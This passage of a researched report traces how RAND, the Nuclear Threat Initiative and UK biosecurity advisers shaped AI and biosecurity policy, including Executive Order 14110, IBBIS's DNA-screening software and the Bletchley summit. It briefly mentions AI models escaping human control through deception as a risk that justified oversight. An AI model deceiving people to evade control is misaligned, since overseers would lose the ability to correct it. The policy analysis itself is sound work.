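Matheny trained in public health at Johns Hopkins, where he later took a doctorate in applied economics. He held an early post at the Center for Biosecurity and was director of research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked on threats to human survival. In 2009 he joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for the US intelligence agencies, and he eventually became its director. He then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

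From March 2021 to June 2022, Matheny held three posts in the Biden White House, at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023), a biography in the Senate's files, describes his work there as leading White House policy on technology and national security. He became head of RAND in July 2022.

In a 2017 speech, Matheny told effective altruists that even "fairly junior positions" in government could "wield incredible influence", according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI*. He also recommended working for think tanks and for contractors that advise agencies on biology and chemistry. A former defence official told Fox News that Matheny had since set out to "infiltrate" such places with people who shared his fears about AI. RAND's spokesperson replied that Matheny wanted talented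 young people to enter public service. Advice to take government jobs is common in Washington, and the speech alone does not show that Matheny directed anyone's work on the order.

Alstott managed research at IARPA on subjects including AI, biosecurity and forecasting. He then worked at the same two White House offices as Matheny before moving to RAND, where he became founding director of its Center for Technology and Security Policy, according to SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025). Unlike Inglesby and Casagrande, Matheny and Alstott were known mainly for intelligence research and security policy, with biosecurity as one subject among several.

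Matheny's early message to Congress reflected that background. In March 2023, four months before Amodei's hearing, he told senators that AI posed special problems for national security. *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) summarises his argument that the companies driving AI were often outside the government's security arrangements, moved faster than policy did, and employed most of the people able to assess the technology.

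### How an outsider's words get into an executive order

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Congress does not vote on it, and the White House need not publish a draft for comment. White House staff write the text and circulate it to the agencies that will have to carry it out. The Office of Management and Budget and the Justice Department normally review it before the president signs. During this process, staff can ask an outside expert for a memo, a definition or proposed wording, which they can use, rewrite or discard.

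Outsiders are most useful on technical points. For example, an official who wants to regulate only the largest AI models needs a number that separates them from the rest, and a specialist can suggest one. Alstott also knew the offices that would handle the draft, because he had worked in them.

The White House can also borrow an expert, who then works under its direction, unlike a RAND researcher who sends in a draft as an outside adviser. The Washington Examiner obtained documents showing that Matheny brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and the government reimbursed it. Buchanan said that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

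### What the order required

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) placed its main reporting duty on developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are AI models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or someone could easily modify them to do so. Examples of such tasks in the order are making it much easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

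Under the definition, a model's ability to escape human control was a reason for federal oversight, as was its usefulness for biological weapons. Amodei had thought dangers like loss of control too abstract for legislators.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department had 90 days to make companies report their training plans, who held the finished models, how they protected them from theft, and how the models performed in red-teaming. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on such tests. Until that guidance existed, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use. This wording did not require companies to run the tests, as Inglesby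 complained to the Senate.

Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ calculations a second for AI training also had to report it. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in about eleven and a half days and the biological one in about 17 minutes.

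The lower threshold could cover biological design tools that used far less computing power than a leading chatbot. But the developer of such a tool could have argued that the duty did not apply under the order's own definition, because a model trained on genetic sequences has not learned from "broad data" and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. Computing power is also only a rough guide to danger, since the amount used in training is a weak indicator of what a model can do.

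Section 4.4 dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". It gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how AI could help people make these weapons or counter them. The department had to consult AI companies and outside testers, tell the president which types of model posed a risk, and recommend ways to oversee their training, release and use.

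The Defense Department had 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The Academies were to examine how AI could increase or reduce biosecurity risks, and whether it would be dangerous to train AI on biological data that the government held or paid for, especially data on pathogens.

The same section covered DNA synthesis screening. It required the Office of Science and Technology Policy to write a framework encouraging suppliers to screen orders and customers. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require grant recipients to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. Elsewhere in the order, Biden told the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether AI could produce biological threats, and agencies to review federal data that might help someone make a weapon.

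### Alstott's recommendations beside the final text

Alstott testified on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) lists Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, as chair of the hearing and Mitt Romney as its senior Republican. Another witness, Dewey Murdick, ran CSET, the think tank Matheny had founded.

Alstott told the senators that existing AI models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics". This was blunter than Amodei's account in July. Alstott cited no study for the claim, and "assisting" could mean anything from giving a useful hint to supplying a workable plan.

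He then made six recommendations. The table compares them with section 4 of the order, which covers safety and security.

| What Alstott recommended | What Biden ordered |
|---|---|
| Owners of very large computing clusters, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, should report them, secure them and check customers who run very large computations. | Owners must report a cluster's location and computing power. The Commerce Department must propose identity checks, but only for foreign customers of US cloud services. |
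| Developers of powerful models should protect them from theft during and after training, perhaps starting at 10²⁶ calculations. | Developers must report how they protect their models. The general threshold is also 10²⁶, but there is no minimum standard of security. |
| Independent assessors should examine these models before and during training and before release, and unsafe ones could be held back. | Developers must report red-teaming results. There is no independent assessor and no power to stop a release. |
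| Companies and agencies should be able to share safety problems under a "safe harbor". | Section 4 contains no safe harbor. |
| Suppliers of custom DNA, and of machines that make it, should verify their customers. | A federal framework encourages customer checks, with federal research funding as the lever. |
| Suppliers should screen orders above a set length for dangerous sequences, using a shared and regularly updated system. | The same framework covers the screening of sequences, and the Department of Homeland Security must test how well screening works. |

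The order addresses the subjects of five of Alstott's six recommendations, but it adopts none of them in full. Alstott wanted the government to set security standards and have outsiders test the models, whereas Biden mostly asked companies to report what they were already doing. On DNA synthesis, Alstott proposed requirements for all suppliers, but the order relied on limiting what federally funded researchers could buy. Senator Ted Cruz therefore overstated the overlap when he wrote that the order "captures all six" recommendations, in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released during Cruz's inquiry into RAND.

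The closest match between the two texts is the figure of 10²⁶. It is good evidence that Alstott and the people writing the order were drawing on the same discussion. It can't show who proposed the number, because Alstott may already have been working on the draft by September and may have taken the figure from it.

The order also contains important biological provisions that Alstott did not mention in his testimony, including the lower threshold for biological models, the Homeland Security assessment, the National Academies study and the review of federal data. RAND may have suggested some of these privately, but the testimony is not evidence that it did.

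### Who says RAND wrote what

Politico made the strongest claim about RAND's role in a December 2023 report. According to Cruz's letter, Politico found that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Alstott used that job title when he testified. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had openly admitted, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped draft it.

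Others exaggerated the report. In *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), DailyAI wrote that RAND's work had included "drafting the final documents", which is different from writing substantial drafts that White House staff then revise. DailyAI also noted that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. That funding is a large part of why RAND's role in the drafting caused controversy.

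RAND has described its part more modestly. According to Senator Cruz, a spokesperson said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and Cruz took this as an attempt to minimise its work. In 2025 a spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that RAND researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it.

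These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. Matheny could tell people about his staff's work without having written any of it, and a "substantial" draft can also be an early one. The remaining disagreement is over how much of RAND's wording stayed in the order, and none of these accounts reproduces the drafts. Cruz opposed the order, which he linked to what he called a censorship campaign. His letter is useful evidence of what Politico and RAND had said, but he based his conclusion about RAND's "outsized role" largely on the Politico report and his own reading of the six recommendations.

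### How much credit RAND deserves

RAND could have written only a small share of the order. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, count more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies. Many of these actions concern matters that Alstott had not raised, such as immigration and civil rights. Even within section 4, his recommendations have little to do with the parts on critical infrastructure or on labelling AI-generated images.

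The government had also been worrying about biology and AI without RAND's prompting. Ekins and Representative Eshoo had raised the subject with the White House in 2022. In his September 2022 order on biotechnology, Biden warned that foreign rivals were using legal and illegal means to acquire American biological data (Federal Register, 2022). The order addressed theft and economic competition, so it does not explain the rules on AI models, but it shows that officials already regarded such data as a security matter.

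The provision on DNA synthesis screening had even more sources. Soice and colleagues had called for screening, as had participants in the Bellagio meeting, and the order directed officials to build on existing government guidance. The White House would probably have included something on screening even if RAND had said nothing.

The evidence of RAND's influence is strongest for the reporting requirement. That requirement needed technical definitions and thresholds, which appear in the part of the order that Politico linked to RAND and that most resembles Alstott's testimony. But officials had to decide that the Defense Production Act could support the requirement, get other departments to accept it, and persuade the president to sign. They also left out Alstott's most demanding proposal, independent assessment with the possibility of holding a model back. On this evidence, RAND probably did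 more to shape how the government would oversee large AI models than to persuade it that biological misuse mattered.

### After the order

A year after the signing, the White House (2024) announced that agencies had completed every action due by then on schedule, including the Homeland Security assessment, the contract for the National Academies study and the screening framework. The administration was judging its own work, and completing these actions on time does not show that they made anyone safer.

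President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then agencies had largely finished the studies, as Fortune (2025) reported, and the revocation could not undo them. It mainly ended the requirement that companies tell the government about their most powerful models before release, which was probably the part of the order that RAND influenced most. Three days later Trump signed another order that, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, directed officials to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI models.

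RAND kept working with the new administration. A RAND spokesperson told Fox News in 2025 that much of the organization's analysis now dealt with parts of Trump's AI Action Plan, including biosecurity and the testing of AI models.

Fortune (2026) reported in May that worries about national security were pushing the Trump administration towards oversight it had once rejected. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced AI systems for national security risks. O'Brien (2026) reported that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead.

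In one respect, this came closer than Biden's order to what Alstott had asked for in 2023, because government experts would examine models directly instead of relying on companies' reports. But companies could choose whether to take part. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed voluntary participation and the absence of mandatory licensing. But its director of innovation policy, Kristian Stout, worried that a review based on classified tests could become compulsory in practice and favour established companies.

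## What did the Nuclear Threat Initiative do about AI, and why did it create IBBIS?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a nonprofit organisation in Washington that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. Sam Nunn, a former Democratic senator from Georgia, and Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, set it up in 2001. In London on 30 October 2023, the day President Biden signed his AI order, NTI published a study of AI and biology. It then started an international forum on the subject and, in February 2024, launched the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which provides free software for DNA synthesis screening.

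NTI had created institutions before IBBIS. In 2006, backed by the investor Warren Buffett, it offered $50 million towards a reserve of reactor fuel under the International Atomic Energy Agency, so that fewer countries would feel they had to enrich uranium themselves. The reserve now operates in Kazakhstan. In 2008 NTI helped found the World Institute for Nuclear Security in Vienna, where people who guard nuclear material compare methods. In both cases NTI found money for something governments had not provided and left others to run it. Its biological programme, NTI | bio, later did the same with IBBIS.

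### The London study

*The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 30 specialists in AI, biosecurity, biology and the governance of new technology, who also discussed early findings at an online workshop in August 2023. Sarah Carter was a science policy consultant, Nicole Wheeler worked at the University of Birmingham, and their three co-authors worked for NTI. Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon Scientific, staff at Google DeepMind and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which sells made-to-order DNA, commented on the draft.

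Sandbrink had written about language models and biological design tools earlier that year. Carter and colleagues added automated science, in which AI takes over one or more steps of research, such as forming a hypothesis, running an experiment with robots or interpreting the results. Chemists had already automated some of their research completely, but living systems were harder to work with, and research on them still needed people. Automation could make design tools more useful, because designs have to be built and tested to find out whether they work, and robots might test far more of them.

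The interviewees disagreed about how dangerous these systems were and which kind was most dangerous. Several thought a language model could quickly bring a newcomer to an undergraduate's or even a doctoral student's understanding of a topic. Some doubted that it helped much more than a search engine or a video of someone doing the work. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would let a wider range of people engineer biology and so carried some risk. That is a much weaker claim than Alstott's warning to the Senate six weeks earlier about existing models. Carter and colleagues also listed obstacles that a chatbot would not remove, including the need for money, laboratory facilities, materials and tacit knowledge.

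NTI ran no tests of its own, so the study is evidence of what a selected group of specialists believed in 2023. It also contains a good reason to distrust confident forecasts. In 2017, AI experts predicted that language models would match human proficiency by 2050, but by 2023 estimates put the date as early as 2024.

#### The six recommendations

The authors wrote the recommendations themselves and did not ask the interviewees to endorse them. They wanted developers to widely adopt existing safeguards, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, limiting harmful output and controlling who could use a model. They also proposed studying measures that might not work or might cost too much, including restrictions on design tools, computing power and biological data. Many design tools were open source, which made access hard to control.

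They asked governments to require DNA synthesis screening by law and to encourage other suppliers, such as contract laboratories, to check their customers. Because some attacks might still get through, they also called for much more spending on pandemic preparedness, including AI tools for detecting outbreaks early.

The last two recommendations concerned institutions. Carter and colleagues thought ordinary rule-making was too slow for AI, and suggested that governments simplify it, write policy with outside experts, or explicitly empower non-governmental bodies to develop safeguards. They also proposed an international "AI-Bio Forum" where developers, officials and biosecurity experts would agree on good practice. NTI had an interest in both ideas, since it was one such body and later ran the forum. But there was also a practical case for bringing these groups together, because few AI developers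 employed many biosecurity experts and few governments employed many people who understood the newest models.

NTI presented the study in London as part of the AI Fringe, a programme of events around the British government's AI Safety Summit that week. According to NTI's *Report Launch*, the speakers were Wheeler, Diggans and Antonia Paterson of Google DeepMind. Jaime Yassif, who led NTI's biological programme and co-wrote the study, welcomed the biosecurity parts of the summit agenda and of Biden's order. In NTI's *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*, she said that after the week's discussions, "we will need to roll up our sleeves and get to work".

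### What the forum has produced

In 2024, more than 25 biosecurity professionals, AI experts and policymakers attended the first meeting of the forum, now called the AIxBio Global Forum. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists members including Diggans, Sella Nevo of RAND, Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, and specialists from India, Jordan, Singapore and several African organisations. Griffin is the only listed member from a leading AI developer, but NTI lists only members who wanted to be named.

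Two members come from China: Weiwen Zhang, who works on biosafety at Tianjin University, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. A private forum can probably hold regular technical discussions between American and Chinese specialists more easily than either government could. NTI and Concordia AI have also started an international working group on better ways to test what AI models can do in biology, according to NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*.

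The forum has two working groups. One deals with biological design tools, and the other watches for new developments and studies how to assess risks and test models. More than 50 experts from AI companies, universities and biosecurity organisations took part in the groups' sessions one autumn, according to Nikki Teran, a consultant to NTI.

In 2025 more than 35 experts signed a statement on the risks. They asked funders of biological research to consider safety and security when deciding which AI models to support. They wanted governments to promote good practice through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives. According to NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025), NTI discussed the statement with diplomats and others in Geneva that year, at a side event to a meeting on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention.

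The forum's main publications in 2026 were two surveys of new technology. The spring edition described steady, incremental progress. Protein design tools had improved, AI coding programs had made computational biology easier to enter, and AI companies were investing heavily in the life sciences. NTI concluded that these small advances added up to a significant change and that governance was falling behind.

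These activities have given specialists in several countries a shared account of the problem. There is less evidence that they have led anyone to change a rule, and NTI's list of the forum's results includes no rule changes. By NTI's figure, fewer than 3% of biological AI models have safeguards against misuse. The recommendation to use safeguards widely has therefore made much less progress among the developers of design tools than among the large chatbot companies.

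### Why NTI wanted a separate organisation

NTI planned IBBIS before ChatGPT existed, originally to make biotechnology as a whole safer. In 2022 NTI presented it to diplomats at the Biological Weapons Convention's review conference in Geneva and planned to launch it by the end of the year. AI later became another reason for IBBIS to exist and a new argument to put to donors.

NTI created IBBIS mainly because few governments supervised risky biology. *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS)* cites the Global Health Security Index, a ranking of countries' preparedness that NTI helps produce. The index found that 94% of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research and no agency responsible for it. NTI also worried that COVID had led to more research on dangerous pathogens and more high-containment laboratories, and that the damage from the pandemic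 might inspire people who wanted to cause harm. It wanted an independent body that would work with the World Health Organization and the UN's disarmament office but concentrate on biosecurity standards and the tools needed to meet them.

IBBIS started with DNA synthesis because screening of orders was mostly voluntary. A supplier that checked them had to pay for software and expert staff, and a rival that didn't could charge less. NTI and the World Economic Forum had brought together technical experts to design a free screening program, the Common Mechanism, that any supplier could use. IBBIS was to be its permanent home.

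IBBIS became a Swiss foundation in 2023, and NTI (2024) launched it publicly at the Munich Security Conference on 15 February 2024, more than a year late. It is based in Geneva, where members of the Biological Weapons Convention meet and the World Health Organization has its headquarters. The Paris Peace Forum had already chosen IBBIS as one of 10 initiatives it would support, from the 70 that took part in its 2023 meeting, according to NTI's *New International Biosecurity Organization Launched to Safeguard Bioscience*.

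IBBIS's executive director, Piers Millett, had worked for the Biological Weapons Convention for more than a decade, and was deputy head of the small UN office that supports it. According to *Piers Millet*, a biography from the American engineering biology consortium EBRC, he also advised the World Health Organization and was vice president for responsibility at iGEM, which runs a student competition in synthetic biology. Like Matheny, he had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Many of the diplomats and scientists IBBIS needed to persuade already knew him, even though the organization was new.

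IBBIS's early money came from philanthropy. It began with an unrestricted grant and was one of the "10 Biggest Bets" of Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs decide where to give. Open Philanthropy, Effective Giving and the Peterson Foundation paid for work on the Common Mechanism, according to its developers' paper *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024).

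### Free software and a seat at ISO

The Common Mechanism is now also known as Commec. A supplier can run it on its own computers without sending customers' orders to anyone else, and outsiders can inspect the code and databases. In July 2026, IBBIS released a second version that runs faster, needs a much smaller download and shows which countries regulate a flagged pathogen. IBBIS has also begun installing the program on cheap refurbished computers for companies with little computing equipment. By the time of its 2026 funding appeal, it had sent out one and received five more requests.

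In that Manifund appeal, *Continued development of Commec, IBBIS's open-source DNA screening tool*, IBBIS says that companies in the United States, the European Union and China use the program, including Dynegene, a large DNA supplier. It says that safety researchers and teams inside leading AI companies also use it, because they can examine all of the code when testing AI systems. IBBIS was asking for money, and it did not give the program's total number of users or market share, so it is hard to tell how much of the world's DNA trade the program covers.

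IBBIS also tries to influence the technical standards that companies follow. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists it as a Category A liaison to the subcommittee on methods for analysing biological molecules. This is a formal partnership reserved for organisations that "make an effective contribution" to a committee's work. IBBIS can comment on drafts and send experts to meetings, but only national standards bodies vote.

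ISO already had a standard on made-to-order DNA with a section on biosecurity. In June 2026 it registered a project for a further part devoted to screening, according to ISO's *Biotechnology — Nucleic acid synthesis — Part 3* (2026). The project is at the earliest stage and may never become a standard. IBBIS has said it works on ISO standards for screening, but ISO's entry doesn't list who proposed the project, so IBBIS's role in it is unclear.

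### What IBBIS can't do without legal powers

An ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and laboratory safety shows how little a voluntary standard may achieve. In 2019, ISO published a standard for managing biological risks in laboratories. Filippa Lentzos, who co-wrote the drug-discovery paper, and Gregory Koblenz, a biosecurity scholar, later documented dozens of the world's highest-containment laboratories. None had signed up to the standard, according to RAND's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025). Some may follow similar practices, but outsiders can't easily check.

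IBBIS is open about having the same problem. Peresson (2025), an IBBIS staff member, warned in slides for an industry conference, *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape*, that weak enforcement leaves gaps in security and puts responsible companies at a disadvantage. IBBIS can't inspect a supplier, fine it, or stop it from selling to unchecked customers. It can't even make sure that companies using its software install updates.

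NTI has tried to use funding where it lacks legal power. In June 2024 it launched the Bio Funders Compact, whose members agree to consider biosecurity when they pay for research. Biden's order had used federal grants in a similar way to encourage screening. CEPI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024) lists the founding signatories as NTI itself, the vaccine funder CEPI, the philanthropic fund Sentinel Bio and the Global Health Security Fund. None of them was a national research agency, though such agencies pay for much of the world's work on pathogens.

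Free software can also make a law easier to pass, because legislators can require screening without forcing small companies to buy an expensive product. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) argues that free tools have greatly reduced the cost of complying, but that screening should still be mandatory. It cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and expects a broadly similar result in the United States. Any such figure depends on a guess about how likely an attack is. The paper's stronger argument is that a legal duty to screen would remove the price advantage of suppliers that don't. IBBIS is advising policymakers in Canada, Britain and the United States so that a free program will be available to meet whatever rules they adopt.

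The software also needs constant maintenance as AI tools improve. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a 2025 study in *Science* that found a weakness in screening programs. The programs' makers fixed it before the study was published. Each such repair needs funding, and IBBIS had not secured the money for another year of work on Commec. It warned that without new funding it would move the program to basic maintenance in November 2026. It was seeking at least $206,000, enough for one full-time developer, computing and overheads.

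## How did biosecurity advisers bring AI risk into the UK government before the Bletchley summit?

In November 2023 the British government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, with biological misuse among the dangers on the agenda. By then, a small group of researchers, mostly linked to Oxford and Cambridge, had been advising ministers and Parliament on pandemics, national resilience and AI together for several years. They had some influence on how Britain organised its defences against disease. But the published evidence suggests that the warning about AI and biological weapons reached government mainly through a new team of AI researchers, who brought in biosecurity experts from the United States.

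### Pandemics and AI as one problem

In July 2019 a parliamentary committee on national security began an inquiry into the government's approach to infectious diseases and bioweapons. One reply came from Cassidy Nelson, a doctor who co-led the biosecurity team at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Written evidence* (Nelson, 2019) describes a four-hour workshop whose participants collected 46 ideas, examined eight in detail and agreed on four recommendations. Such work reached a much larger audience after COVID arrived a few months later.

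The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, began work in 2020, according to TIME. Its best-known early report, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, June 2021), set out how Britain could prepare for disasters far worse than COVID. Its 11 authors included the biosecurity specialists Nelson, Gregory Lewis and Piers Millett (who later ran IBBIS), as well as Jess Whittlestone, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, who worked on AI. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and one of the lead authors, had already advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office, according to his biography in the report.

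There was a practical reason for treating the two subjects together. Before COVID, British planners had assumed that the next pandemic would be influenza, so they were unprepared for a coronavirus. The Future of Humanity Institute used this example when it announced the report. In the same announcement, Angus Mercer, the Centre's chief executive, said that Britain had a rare chance to prepare for extreme risks, "especially risks from pandemics and AI". The government had promised an AI strategy, a resilience strategy and a review of biosecurity, and he wanted extreme risks to be central to all three. COVID was good evidence that officials prepare for the disaster they expect, but it was not evidence of how likely AI was to cause one.

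In his *Written evidence* to Parliament, Ord also proposed two new units. One, within UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, would study AI and biosecurity risks and improve forecasting. The other, in the Cabinet Office or the Treasury, would give officials reasons to think about the long term when making spending decisions.

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made a similar case to the officials writing the resilience strategy. In *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, it wrote that Britain had "world class extreme risks policy experts", and named itself and the Future of Humanity Institute. It also recommended *Future Proof*, which its staff had helped to write. An official who consulted all three organisations would have met many of the same people.

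The Centre for Long-Term Resilience recruited from established biosecurity institutions. It hired Sophie Rose, a former research fellow at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, to build its biosecurity programme (*CLTR appoints Sophie Rose to lead its biosecurity policy work*). Cassidy Nelson, whom it appointed head of biosecurity policy, had worked in public health in Australia and consulted for the World Health Organization and the US Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (*CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy*).

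Matt Clifford, an investor who ran the start-up programme Entrepreneur First, interviewed Mercer, Lewis and their co-author Sophie Dannreuther a week after the report came out. The interview, for his podcast episode *Future Proof*, concentrated on biosecurity. Two years later, Clifford was one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit. He therefore knew the group's argument well before Rishi Sunak took up AI safety, though the interview does not show that he adopted it.

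### What the Biological Security Strategy said about AI

Britain published its first Biological Security Strategy in 2018. Ministers decided to replace it after COVID, and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government departments, asked the public for evidence. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience responded and then took part in several roundtables with the officials responsible. It later welcomed several commitments that matched its own and other organisations' recommendations, including a lead minister for biosecurity and a senior official accountable for carrying out the strategy.

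The Centre's account is modest and believable, but the Centre was one adviser among many. *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry on The Biological Security Strategy* (Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues, 2022) included the views of 11 other academics. Ministers also had their own obvious reasons to put someone in charge after a pandemic that had killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

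Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, launched the government's new biological security strategy on 12 June 2023. He told Parliament it would prepare the country for future pandemics and harden its defences against biological weapons. The government promised regular exercises, a "Biothreats Radar" to bring together data on outbreaks, and a Biosecurity Leadership Council where officials would meet companies and academics.

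The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023) presents AI mostly as an opportunity. Officials counted 18 drug candidates from AI companies in clinical trials, up from none in 2020. They gave a full-page case study to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind had consulted more than 30 experts, some of them in biosecurity, before releasing the system to everyone.

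The government named AI in only one sentence about the danger. It warned that combining biology with robotics, machine learning and AI was creating "new cyberbiosecurity risk", meaning security weaknesses where computers and biology meet. In the same passage, it worried that more people now had the skills for high-risk research and that someone might misuse DNA synthesis. It cited a 2018 paper by Kevin Esvelt, whose students later questioned chatbots about pandemics. Elsewhere it cited Tom Inglesby on the re-creation of the extinct horsepox virus. American biosecurity specialists had therefore influenced the document, but through work they did before language models became a concern.

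The chapter on preventing misuse doesn't mention language models or chatbots, although ChatGPT had been available for six months. This is probably because academics were submitting their evidence in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The government was also tentative about DNA synthesis screening, saying only that its approach "could include" incentives to check orders and customers, and requirements for people who sold or used benchtop machines that make DNA.

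Academics could also join government temporarily, on secondment. Lalitha Sundaram, a Cambridge researcher who had co-written the evidence with Hobson, joined the Biosecurity Leadership Council in September 2023. In October she began a secondment to the Foreign Office to study changes in the life sciences, according to the University of Cambridge's *Building a secure and resilient world*. Her posting, part of a scheme for 44 academics, came four months after the strategy. It is evidence that officials wanted outside knowledge of biology, but it does little to explain how they came to worry about AI.

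### The Taskforce and its biological partners

The government's March 2023 white paper on AI gave little attention to catastrophic risks. In April ministers announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, Computer Weekly reported. They first presented it as a way to help Britain adopt the next generation of safe AI, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. In September they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in assessing threats to public safety and global security.

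Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written the annual *State of AI Report*, chaired the taskforce. When he arrived in June, the science department employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. His first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), warned, for example, that models that became better at writing software could increase cyber threats, and that those that became better at modelling biology could "escalate biosecurity threats". Hogarth wanted the government to test for these abilities itself, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

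None of the seven people on Ian Hogarth's first advisory board at the Frontier AI Taskforce was a biosecurity specialist. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers. Three members came from national security, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, joined to advise on how people used AI in front-line services. Matt Clifford was vice-chair.

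Hogarth got his biological expertise from outside organisations. In September he named Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton of RAND as partners. Gryphon Scientific, which had tested Anthropic's models, joined in the following weeks. Vigilance Security Magazine's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* reported that Gryphon and two British firms would study how AI could improve people's abilities in specialised fields and how well existing safeguards worked. Their findings would inform discussions with governments, AI companies and civil society groups.

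This gave the British government access to people who had already done the work, which was sensible with a summit two months away. It also meant that the British and American governments were relying on some of the same experts. Alstott was advising the White House on its AI order that autumn, and Dario Amodei had based his Senate warning on Gryphon's tests. When both governments then expressed concern about biology, their agreement was weaker evidence than if they had investigated separately.

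Some of the Taskforce's staff had also worked on pandemics or alongside people who did. Its director, Ollie Ilott, had gained crisis experience running the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic, and had then led the prime minister's domestic private office. Jade Leung was one of the AI specialists behind *Future Proof* and already belonged to the circle that discussed pandemics and AI together. She had since worked on governance at OpenAI, and she joined the Taskforce by the end of October, as Hogarth announced in the second *Frontier AI Taskforce* report (2023). Neither Ilott nor Leung had made a career in biosecurity.

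### Biology at the summit

On 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak announced that an AI Safety Institute would continue the Taskforce's work. It would examine everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks", but he didn't want to "rush to regulate", according to Heale in the Spectator. Just before the summit, the government also published a discussion paper on the risks of AI, a decision it later called unusual. The paper listed help with biological and chemical weapons among the possible misuses of advanced models.

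The Taskforce opened the summit with ten-minute demonstrations on four subjects: misuse, harm to society, loss of human control, and unpredictable progress. Biological weapons came under misuse, so they were on the programme alongside risks that had long concerned AI researchers. Biosecurity groups also used the occasion, and NTI launched its own study of AI and biology in London that week.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said they were especially concerned about the risks of advanced AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. This was a diplomatic success for people who had wanted governments to take the subject seriously, and China's signature meant the concern was not limited to Western allies. But the declaration did not require any country to test AI models or screen DNA orders.

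### Did the network set the agenda?

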